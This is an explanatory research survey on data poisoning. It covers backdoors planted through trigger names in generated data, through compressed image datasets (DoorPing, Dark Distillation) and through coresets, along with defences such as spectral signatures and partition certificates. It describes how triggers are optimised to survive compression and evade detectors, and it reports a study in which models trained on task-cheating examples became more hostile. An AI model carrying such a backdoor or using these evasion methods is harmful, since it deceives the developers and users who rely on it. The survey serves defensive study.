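| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 18.0% |

Students in these experiments answered in English when the user had another name or no name. The longer training that comes with more data doesn't explain the result, because 5,000 poisoned lists alone still gave 0% after as many training steps as the largest mixture. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data never gave more than 4.0%.

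With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the effect was only 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% of the lists were poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Clean data could still dilute the poison when there were very few poisoned lists. With 500 poisoned lists, the best results from two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With that many clean lists, most training batches contained no poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, there was no such drop with as many as 400,000 clean ones.

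### Old bird names and mislabelled digits

The German experiment relies on subliminal learning, but Clarke and colleagues found the same effect without a teacher model. In one experiment, a user asks for a bird species and the answer is an outdated name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Training on these names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

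With 600 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave such answers to Michael 8.1% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users called James and Alice received current names from the same book. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, and to 77.3% in a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed low for other users. The true rates are probably well below these, because the language model used as a judge was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that this judge had flagged in related runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent nineteenth-century persona.

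The other experiment used a small image classifier and handwritten digits. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of those four digits, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training set raised the rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the clean data had to resemble the poison to strengthen the attack.

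The attack already worked on the digits 0 to 4 without the extra clean data, but it was easy to notice because the classifier labeled 83.5% of those digits as 7 even when they had no patch. With the clean pictures added, the classifier learned to do this only when the patch was present, which made the backdoor broader and better hidden.

### Shifting the blame from the task to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. The student can attribute the tendency towards German to the task (continuing number lists) or to the trigger (the name Michael). Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the two contributions, and $\theta$ the full strength of the tendency in the poisoned lists. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean lists, training minimises

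$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + n_c\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\, b_{\text{trig}}^2.$$

The first term is the error on poisoned lists, which contain both the task and the trigger. The second is the error on clean lists, which contain the task but no tendency towards German. The last two terms penalise changes to the original model. The name is a minor feature of the prompt compared with the task, so the student has to change more to use it, and $c$ is therefore much larger than $a$.

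Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{b_{\text{task}}} = \frac{a + n_c}{c}, \qquad \frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}.$$

The researchers use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the student attributes 96% of the tendency to the task and 3% to the name. An everyday question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so the student answers in English. With 100,000 clean lists, attributing the tendency to the task would cause an error on every one of them, so the student attributes 1% to the task and 76% to the name.

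Clean examples of a different task have less effect, so the model replaces $n_c$ with $q\,n_c$, where $q$ ranges from 1 for the same task to 0 for an unrelated one. This fits the finding that students never answered in German when general instructions replaced all the clean lists.

No matter how much clean data there is, $b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$ can't exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$. This ceiling depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. It is 77% for 5,000 poisoned lists and 21% for 400.

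Measurements inside two students support the explanation. The student trained only on poisoned lists had shifted slightly towards German for every name, while the one trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean lists had shifted strongly, and only for Michael. But two of the theoretical model's predictions don't match the experiments. It predicts that with closely matched clean data, the poison's effect should peak when half the lists are poisoned, but the effect peaked at about a third. It also predicts that poison alone should never work, yet Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German every time from only 200,000 poisoned lists.

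### When dilution does work

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. Clarke and colleagues report that a hidden trait almost stopped passing to the student when 25% of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

The trigger can explain the difference. Without one, nothing in a prompt tells the student whether the biased or the unbiased teacher wrote the answer, so the clean examples directly contradict the poisoned ones. Removing the trigger from the regression leaves a single weight $b$, with the solution

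$$\frac{b}{\theta} = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c + a},$$

which is almost exactly the poison's share of the data. This gets the direction right but not the size, because it predicts that 25% clean data would remove only about a quarter of the trait. A tendency may have to reach a certain strength before it shows in a model's answers. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their examples, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some that had exceeded 90%.

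The same regression may explain why the number of poisoned examples mattered so much in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both paired each poisoned example with a clean one, in which a harmful question without the trigger received a refusal. The rest of their clean data was ordinary instructions. If those instructions count as unrelated, then $q\,n_c$ equals $n_p$, and the formula depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Nobody has tested whether the regression applies to these attacks.

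Poisoning can lower a model's general quality without a trigger, and in theory the damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data. Halder and colleagues treat the training loss as an average of the clean and poisoned losses, weighted by their shares. A small share $\varepsilon$ of poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it should rise in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, and halving the share should cut the damage to a quarter. In their language models, however, the exponent was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. They suspect that rare but informative examples make the real relationship less smooth.

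| Where the poison enters | Attack | What success depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Web pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Number, about 250 documents |
| Web pretraining | Malicious command after a trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Neither alone, in noisy single runs |
| Web pretraining | General loss of quality (Halder and colleagues) | Share |
| Image collections | Wrong picture for a word (Shan and colleagues) | Share of the pictures of that concept, about 2% |
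| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful answers after a trigger (Souly and colleagues, Tan and colleagues) | Number, from tens of examples |
| Preference data | Harmful answers after a trigger (Rando and Tramèr) | About 5%, but in only one dataset |
| Generated data | Hidden trait without a trigger (Draganov and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues) | Share |
| Generated data | Hidden trait with a trigger (Clarke and colleagues) | A minimum number, plus similar clean data |

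These results suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how much clean data contradicts them. Ordinary web pages don't contain a secret trigger, so training on another trillion tokens of them wouldn't teach the model to ignore it. A false claim is contradicted only by accurate pages on the same subject, so an attacker could distort an obscure subject with few documents even in a huge dataset. The preference result is the main exception, since it involved a secret trigger and still took thousands of poisoned conversations.

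### A dataset that passes its own test

A developer who buys a dataset might fine-tune a small model on it and look for odd behaviour before adding it to their other training data. The 5,000 poisoned number lists would pass this test, because a model trained only on them never answers in German. They become harmful when the developer mixes them with clean lists from elsewhere. Testing the finished mixture is safer, but it reveals the problem only if a test question contains the trigger.

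This can happen without an attacker. Some developers use inoculation prompting, which means training a model on examples of bad behaviour together with an instruction that asks for it, in the hope that the model will then behave badly only when told to. Clarke and colleagues tried this with examples of cheating on graded tasks. Qwen3-8B trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the original model. The rate rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the examples were normal answers to similar tasks. It reached 9.7% when the clean examples were general instructions, so the rate can rise even if the clean data doesn't closely match the bad examples. With an ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

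Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing data, but have not tested this. Their language-model experiments covered only two small models, nearly always fine-tuned with LoRA, and none involved pretraining. Within those limits, a partial clean-up can make matters worse. When they replaced 21,000 of the 30,000 poisoned lists with clean ones, German answers to Michael rose from 0% to 58.7%.

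## Can a backdoor survive when a dataset is compressed into a few examples?

Some developers use dataset distillation to replace thousands of real examples with a few artificial ones, which saves storage and computing time whenever someone trains a new model. A backdoor's trigger is a small detail in a small share of the data, so it may well disappear during distillation. For a while, researchers regarded compressed datasets as fairly safe from backdoors.

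### Squeezing 50,000 pictures into 100

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, describe an early example in which 100 artificial pictures replaced the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. A model trained on those 100 classified 64.6% of new pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for a model trained on the full set.

The method solves one optimisation problem inside another. Let $X$ be the full dataset, $S$ the small artificial one, and $\ell$ the error of a model with parameters $\theta$. Then

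$$S^* = \arg\min_{S}\ \ell(X;\,\theta_S), \qquad \text{where } \theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell(S;\,\theta).$$

The inner problem is to train a model on the artificial pictures. The outer problem is to adjust the pixels of those pictures to reduce the model's error on the real ones. The two steps repeat hundreds of times, which takes a lot of computation because each adjustment depends on how the training went.

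Gradient matching is a cheaper alternative. It compares the direction in which the artificial pictures would move the model's parameters with the direction in which the real ones would, and adjusts the artificial pictures until the two agree:

$$\min_{S}\ \sum_{h} d\big(\nabla_{\theta^h}\ell(S;\theta),\ \nabla_{\theta^h}\ell(X;\theta)\big),$$

where $h$ runs over the layers of the network and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. If the directions agree throughout training, a model trained on $S$ ends up with roughly the same parameters as one trained on $X$.

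Looking through a compressed dataset would do little to reveal a backdoor, even though a compressed CIFAR-10 has only 100 pictures at ten per class, or ten at one per class, and anyone could view them all in a minute. Even untampered pictures are abstract patterns with little fine detail, and a buyer has no clean version for comparison.

An attacker can't reliably plant a backdoor by adding a trigger in the usual way after the dataset is compressed. When Liu and colleagues poisoned one of 100 compressed images, the backdoor worked only 15.2% of the time.

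### Poisoning before and during compression

Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker who runs a compression service or sells compressed datasets. For their first and simplest attack, they put a small white square in the corner of 1% of the original pictures, gave those pictures a false label and compressed the dataset as usual. This attack doesn't require control of the compression, so an outsider who poisons the source data could also attempt it.

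They then developed a stronger attack, DoorPing, which keeps changing the trigger during compression. Before each update of the artificial pictures, the attacker adjusts the square's pixels so that they strongly activate part of the current model. The attacker then puts the new square on 1% of the real pictures.

The table shows how often each attack worked with ten artificial pictures per class. The ranges cover two compression methods (the original one and gradient matching) and two network designs. Clean models gave the attacker's label to between 4.2% and 12.0% of pictures with the trigger.

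| Dataset | Fixed white square | Trigger updated during compression |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10.2–12.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10.5–69.2% | 99.9–100% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 9.3–13.6% | 81.1–100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 33.3–79.7% | 69.3–100% |

The fixed square did little or nothing in 11 of the 16 settings. Compression can therefore protect against an attacker who can access only the source data, though not reliably. The attacker who updates the trigger succeeded at least 97% of the time in 14 settings. Neither attack noticeably reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

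The compression objective helps to explain why a fixed trigger often disappears. If a share $\rho$ of the dataset is poisoned, the error that the compression tries to reduce is

$$\ell = (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,\ell_{\text{poison}}.$$

When $\rho$ is 1%, getting every poisoned picture wrong raises the loss about as much as getting 1% of the clean pictures wrong. With room for only 100 pictures, preserving what dogs and trucks look like lowers the loss more than preserving a white square. DoorPing probably succeeds because it turns the trigger into something the model already responds to strongly, so preserving it takes little room.

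An attacker who can't change the trigger can poison more of the original pictures or use a larger square. On STL10, the fixed square worked 99% of the time in one setting, but only when half of the pictures were poisoned. Doubling the square's width and height raised its success on Fashion-MNIST from 10.3% to 92.9% in one setting, but barely helped on STL10.

Even the updated trigger can fail under extreme compression. With one picture per class, gradient matching reduced DoorPing's success to between 9% and 28%. The compressed data was also nearly useless for training accurate models. On SVHN, which has ten digits, models trained on it were right about 11% of the time, no better than guessing. But with the original compression method, also with one picture per class, DoorPing still worked at least 99.7% of the time.

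A buyer may train a different kind of network from the one the attacker used to compress the data. When Liu and colleagues compressed the data by gradient matching on a small network called ConvNet, the backdoor worked every time in two other designs, AlexNet and VGG11, on all four datasets. With the original method, the backdoor transferred much less reliably, but the data itself also transferred less well, and many of the models trained on it were close to guessing even on clean pictures.

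### Nine defences against DoorPing

Liu and colleagues tested nine defences and concluded that their attack could practically circumvent them all, but that conclusion is too strong for at least one defence.

STRIP checks inputs to a finished model by overlaying other pictures on them. It flags an input if the model's answer stays the same, which suggests that a trigger is controlling the answer. STRIP missed at most 11% of triggered pictures in 14 of 16 settings, but all of them in the other two. The attacker can respond by using an earlier version of the trigger, because the finished model still reacts to many earlier versions. In one test, this got about 60% of the triggered pictures past STRIP but lowered the backdoor's success rate to about 77%.

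SPECTRE, which looks for statistically unusual training examples, identified the poisoned pictures perfectly on SVHN when the attacker used the original compression method. On STL10, where half of the pictures tested were poisoned, it was right at most half the time.

The remaining defences either found nothing or made the model less accurate. Two pass each input through a network that tries to remove the trigger. This usually reduced the backdoor's success rate, but also removed useful detail and lowered accuracy. Another defence retrains the model on clean data, guided by a clean model, but here it produced models that put every picture in the same class.

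Removing suspicious pictures would be difficult even with a perfect detector. In DoorPing, the poisoned artificial pictures are all in the class the attacker wants the model to choose. If all ten pictures in that class carry the trigger, removing them leaves the class with no examples.

### Why some triggers are easier to compress

Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*, tried to explain mathematically which triggers survive. They used a kernel method, a type of model that classifies a new picture by its similarity to the training pictures. The solution to the inner problem then has an exact formula, so no repeated training is needed:

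$$f_S(x)^\top = k(x, X_S)\,\big[k(X_S, X_S) + N_S\lambda I\big]^{-1} Y_S.$$

Here $X_S$ and $Y_S$ are the $N_S$ artificial pictures and their labels, $k$ measures similarity, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the model from fitting the pictures too closely.

Let $\tilde D$ be the poisoned dataset and $f_{\tilde D}$ a model trained on all of it. Chung and colleagues divide the backdoor's expected error on new triggered pictures into three parts:

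$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D}\,\ell(f_{\tilde D}(x),\, y)}_{\text{conflict}} + \underbrace{\min_S \mathbb{E}_{\tilde D}\,\ell(f_S(x),\, f_{\tilde D}(x))}_{\text{projection}}\Big) + \text{generalisation gap}.$$

The conflict loss measures how much the poisoned examples contradict the clean ones. Suppose the clean data labels dogs and cats correctly, while the poisoned data swaps the labels without adding a trigger. No model can fit both, even without compression. A clear trigger reduces the conflict because the model can use it to tell poisoned examples from clean ones.

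The projection loss measures how much information is lost when the dataset shrinks. Chung and colleagues compare this to summarising a 10,000-word article in 100 words, which works well only if the article is simple. A trigger is more likely to survive if it fits easily into the compressed version of the clean data.

The generalisation gap is the difference between the triggered pictures in the dataset and new ones. The theoretical limit on this gap depends on how much triggered pictures can differ from one another. A larger trigger covers more of each picture and makes them more alike.

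The factor $1/\rho$ shows why rare poison is at a disadvantage. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the upper limit on the backdoor's error allows for 100 times the combined conflict and projection losses. The backdoor may still work much better than this limit guarantees.

The experiments fit the prediction about size. When CIFAR-10 was reduced to 100 pictures, a white square 2 pixels wide worked 65.7% of the time, one 4 pixels wide worked 90.6%, and one that covered the whole picture always worked. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned result. The largest square is hardly hidden, since it makes every picture the same blank white.

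Chung and colleagues therefore made the trigger partly transparent and optimised its pattern to reduce the conflict and projection losses. When CIFAR-10 was compressed to 100 pictures, a transparent white trigger worked 75.9% of the time, and the optimised one always worked. When GTSRB, a set of traffic sign pictures, was compressed to 430, optimising the pattern raised the success rate from 62.7% to 95.3%.

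In the same comparison, DoorPing averaged 80% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on the traffic signs, with standard deviations of 40 and 30 points. These figures are consistent with DoorPing working perfectly in most runs and failing completely in the rest. The optimised trigger was more consistent and took less computing time, because the attacker chooses it before compression starts. An attacker who can poison the source data but not control the compression might therefore be able to use it, but would still need to know a lot about the clean data.

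The theory covers only one compression method, and the results changed when Chung and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common deep network, on the compressed CIFAR-10. White squares up to 8 pixels wide worked only 13% to 25% of the time, while a 16-pixel square worked 81.3%. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from about 42% to between 23% and 29%.

They tested eight defences on the ResNets. Against the optimised trigger on the smaller CIFAR-10 set, four defences did not reduce the backdoor's success at all, three reduced accuracy too much, and the last cut the backdoor's success by about half. The plain white trigger was less robust than they suggest. A version of STRIP that cleans training data stopped the whole-picture trigger in every run and lowered accuracy only from 29.0% to 25.7%.

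Researchers have since extended the attacks to distribution matching, which makes the artificial pictures resemble the real ones in a model's internal features. *SNEAKDOOR* (2026) describes an attack that adds pictures containing a trigger before this compression, and treats the choice of poison as an optimisation problem. It reports that a trigger that looks the same in every picture tends to fade during compression.

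### Changing a dataset that someone else compressed

The owner of a dataset has little reason to poison it. *Dark Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) considers an outsider who intercepts a clean compressed dataset, alters it and passes it on, without having seen the original images or knowing how the owner compressed them.

The attacker needs substitutes for the real pictures, because the trigger has to work on real pictures later. To make them, the attacker trains a model on the compressed dataset, then starts from random noise and adjusts it until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. The results don't look like photographs, but the model's internal features for them resemble those for real pictures. The attacker adds the trigger to these substitutes and uses them to revise the compressed dataset, balancing two aims:

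$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{training path}}.$$

The first term is low when a model links the trigger to the attacker's label. The second term is low when the altered pictures move a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the originals. Minimizing the second term is a form of gradient matching, this time with the clean compressed dataset as the target.

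For CIFAR-10 with one artificial picture per class, the whole process took 41.5 seconds on a single graphics card. The backdoor worked every time, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 27.8% to 25.8%.

The damage was much easier to notice on better datasets. With 50 pictures per class, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.7% to 89.3%. On a version of CIFAR-10 made by distribution matching, it fell from 54.2% to 35.3%. Yang, Yan and colleagues call the loss acceptable, but a buyer who knew what score to expect would probably complain about a 19-point drop.

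The attack's success also depended on the network the attacker used. The results above are for ConvNet. With three other designs, average success rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 18% to 77%, with large differences between runs. In one test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with ten pictures per class, the attack succeeded 41.9% of the time and cut accuracy from 23.3% to 8.4%.

Yang, Yan and colleagues did not test any defences, but the owner could stop this attack by publishing a hash of the file through a separate, trusted channel. Hashes suit compressed datasets better than web pictures because a compressed dataset is a finished file that nobody needs to change. A hash would not help if the owner was the attacker or had unknowingly compressed poisoned data.

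### Coresets can leave poison out

A coreset consists of real examples, so the selection rule determines whether a poisoned example survives intact or disappears. Poisoned fine-tuning examples that score well can survive quality-based selection, but *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) shows that another rule can remove nearly all the poison.

The defence relies on image classifiers usually learning a backdoor quickly. A trigger is a simple clue that always leads to the same label, so the model soon becomes confident about poisoned pictures. It stays uncertain for longer about difficult clean ones, such as a cat in an unusual position. A rule that keeps the pictures the model can still learn from will therefore tend to leave out the poisoned ones.

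Uncertainty at a single moment is unreliable, because it varies during training and the gap between clean and poisoned pictures narrows towards the end. Zhao and Wressnegger instead average it over $T$ passes through the data:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{norm}\Big(-\sum_{c} p_t(c \mid x)\,\log p_t(c \mid x)\Big).$$

Here $p_t(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ after pass $t$. The inner sum is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread across classes, and the normalisation puts all passes on the same scale. After a short warm-up that sets the size of the coreset, the model trains on all the data. After each pass, an extra step lowers the model's confidence on pictures that are already difficult for it, which widens the gap between them and the poison. The developer then keeps the pictures with the highest scores and trains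 a new model on them from scratch.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested this defence on CIFAR-10 against eight backdoors, most of them at a poisoning rate of 5%. Without the defence, every backdoor worked at least 95% of the time. With it, they worked 1.8% of the time on average and 5.7% at most, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 94.4%. The coresets contained 54% to 58% of the data, and at most about 0.5% of each was poisoned. The procedure took about as long as ordinary training.

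Other rules for choosing a coreset did worse. One common rule picks examples that cover the whole range of the data, so it keeps poisoned pictures, which are part of that range.

### When the coreset itself is poisoned

The defence discards data that isn't needed to train the model. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested it against an attacker who removes this spare data first. The attacker selects the most informative half of CIFAR-10, poisons it and publishes the result as a dataset. The table compares this with poisoning the full dataset. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, relative to training on the same poisoned data without a defence.

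| Trigger | Success after defence, full dataset | Change in accuracy | Success after defence, poisoned coreset | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coloured square | 1.0% | −0.2 | 1.2% | −1.2 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.8% | +0.1 | 1.3% | −1.6 |
| Pattern that varies by picture | 1.2% | −0.2 | 1.1% | −1.8 |
| Slight warping | 0.9% | +0.1 | 4.4% | −1.9 |

The defence still removed almost all of the poison, but it now lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 1.9 points. It kept about 76% of the coreset, or roughly 19,000 pictures, compared with at least 27,000 from the full dataset. A model trained on the undefended coreset, which was half the size of the full dataset, was as accurate as one trained on all the data. The loss therefore came from the defence removing pictures that the model needed. It would presumably be far greater for a dataset with only ten pictures per class,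 though nobody has tested the defence on one.

An attacker who knows the rule can also try to make the poison look informative. When Zhao and Wressnegger put triggers on the pictures with the highest scores, the backdoors worked between 1.3% and 11.7% of the time after the defence. Giving half of the poisoned pictures random labels worked better, with success rates of up to 30.0%. But the random labels weakened the attack, which worked at most 79% of the time without a defence.

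They did not test poison optimised to keep a model uncertain, such as the pictures Zhi and colleagues designed for active learning. That may be the harder test, because the attack targets nearly the same rule.

### Beyond small pictures

The attacks on dataset distillation offer little evidence about large commercial models. The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Chung and colleagues both used pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Neither of the compression methods that Liu and colleagues attacked works with batch normalisation, a standard component of many image networks. Few developers would rely on the compressed datasets for a real product, because they produce weak classifiers. With ten pictures per class, gradient matching gave an accuracy of only 31% to 36% on CIFAR-10. Better compression would make the datasets more useful, but it might also preserve triggers better, since most of the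 attacks by Liu and colleagues became stronger with more artificial pictures per class.

Text is harder than images for both developers and attackers, because gradient matching changes pixels by tiny amounts and words can't be changed in equally small steps. Little has been published on backdoors in compressed text, though *InkDrop* (2026), which describes another attack on compressed images, cites a study called "Risk of text backdoor attacks under dataset distillation". Results for images give little idea of how well backdoors in compressed text would work on language models.

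Coresets are easier to apply to text because they keep real sentences. Zhao and Wressnegger tried their defence on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After the defence, a backdoor triggered by a rare word worked 4.9% of the time and one triggered by a sentence structure worked 12.7% of the time, with accuracy at about 92%. In both tests the model chose between two labels, which is much simpler than writing an answer.

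## What do standard defences assume about the data, and where do the assumptions fail?

Zhao and Wressnegger's defence works only because image classifiers learn most backdoors quickly. As Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, every backdoor defence needs some such assumption, about either the poison or the clean data, to tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures with an added hat as cats. But a correctly labelled cat in a hat is a reasonable training example. Some backdoors don't need an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ordinary photograph can make an ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball.

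Researchers developed most standard defences for labelled images used unchanged in training. These defences' assumptions often fit less well when a model has selected, written or compressed the data.

### Poison is rare and looks unusual to a model

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find poison using a model's activations. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations in its last hidden layer. For each label, an algorithm sorts the examples into two groups with similar activations. For example, an attacker might add stickers to pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limits. The model would give these pictures the same answer as real speed-limit signs, but it would be reacting to the sticker. In tests on digits,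 traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poison ended up in a different group from the clean examples.

The algorithm makes two groups even when there is no poison, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Clean examples tend to split about evenly, so a much smaller group is suspicious. This test fails if the attacker has poisoned half of the examples with that label. A slower check is to retrain the model without the suspicious group and see how it classifies those examples. If it classifies images labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poison.

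Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead. Let $R(x)$ be the model's internal features for example $x$, $\bar R$ their average over all examples with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which those features vary most. The score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \big((R(x) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

A cluster of poisoned examples far from the rest makes the data vary more in the cluster's direction. The vector $v$, the direction in which the data varies most, then points roughly towards the poison, so the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The developer removes the top scorers and retrains. On CIFAR-10, as few as 250 poisoned pictures, or 5% of one category, created a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. This defence often removed all the poison and brought the backdoor's success rate to within 1% of the rate for a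 clean model.

The developer must guess an upper limit on the amount of poison, because the method removes 1.5 times that number of examples. Very rare poison is also harder to separate. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the average poisoned example and the average clean one are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_P - \mu_D \rVert \ge \sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\sigma$ limits the spread of each group in any direction. At a share of 5%, the required distance is about 11 times $\sigma$. At 0.1% it is about 77 times. The method may work at smaller distances, but the proof gives little comfort for pretraining, where the share can be far lower. Web text also has no labels to group examples by.

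Attackers can make poisoned data look less unusual. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures designed to have nearly the same internal features as clean ones. In each test, the spectral signatures defence flagged 135 of 800 pictures, 100 of the 800 being poisoned, but in most tests it found none of the poison. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found that poisoned and clean data separate for a wide range of known attacks, but not for attacks designed to prevent it.

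Whether poisoned data looks unusual also depends on the model. Unlike image classifiers, models that match images with captions learn poisoned pairs slowly, because the picture and caption don't belong together. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) bases a defence on this slow learning. Every few passes through the data, the model trains on each image with the most similar caption from a random pool instead of its own. This cut the success rate of attacks on chosen pictures from 93.75% to 12.5% and stopped backdoors completely. The defence suits web data with a few mismatched pairs, but it might work less well against pictures altered to fool a captioning model, because they already resemble the false caption.

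The assumption that poison is rare can fail for quality-selected and synthetic data. Poison made up about 45% of the data left after the strictest selection by Li and colleagues. In the strongest attack by Liang and colleagues, up to 88% of the synthetic answers contained the planted sentence, so clean answers were the minority.

### Each example can be judged by itself

Filters and language-model judges usually score one example at a time. This works for openly harmful answers, but not when the harm comes from a pattern across many examples, as with hidden preferences. Suppose a harmless word should appear in the preferred answer in 50% of 10,000 comparisons, but a dishonest curator has raised this to 52%. Chance would rarely move the count more than 100 from 5,000, so a count of 5,200 is strong evidence of tampering. But the tampering isn't visible in any single comparison, and to detect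 it the developer has to know which word to count.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* shows that traits hidden in the choice of preference pairs can pass to different student models. Its search of the whole dataset could recover these traits, such as a tendency to flatter users. Similarly, only a comparison across pages would reveal a campaign to plant opinions in web comments.

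A judge also can't tell from reading an example how it will change a model. Li and colleagues found that some high-quality examples push a model's lower and middle layers in much the same direction as openly harmful ones.

### The number of poisoned examples is bounded

Some defences come with a proof that a limited amount of poison can't change a model's answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into partitions, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a partition using only the example's content, so adding or removing an example changes one partition and at most one vote.

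Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. Each altered partition can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Apart from ties, the answer can't change as long as the number of altered partitions is at most

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300, then $r = 200$. Switching 200 votes produces a 500–500 tie, so the exact limit is 200 if the tie-breaking rule favours the original winner and 199 if it doesn't. This guarantee, called a certificate, covers any poison, including kinds that no detector would recognise. Replacing an example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the new version may land in a different partition, so the same vote tolerates only about 100 replacements.

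Partition-based defences train each model on a small part of the data, which limits what it can learn. Levine and Feizi certified the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 additions or removals of training images on handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many useful features appear in only a few examples, so most partitions won't contain them. Certifying a language model against 250 poisoned web documents would take at least 500 models, even if they all agreed, each trained on at most 0.2% of the pretraining data.

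Fine-tuning makes the approach more practical. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of an AI agent using software tools among 500 small fine-tuned models. For the median test request, the certificate guaranteed that an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different tool. For a longer answer, the certificate is only as strong as the one for its most vulnerable token. The models together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning, but running them one after another on a single graphics card raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

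Now suppose a developer trains 1,000 models on 100,000 synthetic examples, about 100 per partition. An attacker has planted only a few examples in the generator's training data, but the generator taints 0.5% of its answers. That makes 500 poisoned examples. If they fall into partitions at random, the expected number of affected partitions is

$$1000\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{500}\right] \approx 394,$$

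nearly twice the limit for a vote of 700 to 300. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees the answer only against about 200 altered partitions. What fails is its premise, that the attacker can't alter more than that. The few examples planted upstream don't enter the calculation at all.

Even 500 may be too low, because the theorem compares the training set with the one the developer would have had without the attack. A poisoned generator might word every answer slightly differently, which would change all 100,000 examples. Most of those changes would be harmless, but experiments on hidden preferences show that small differences can matter.

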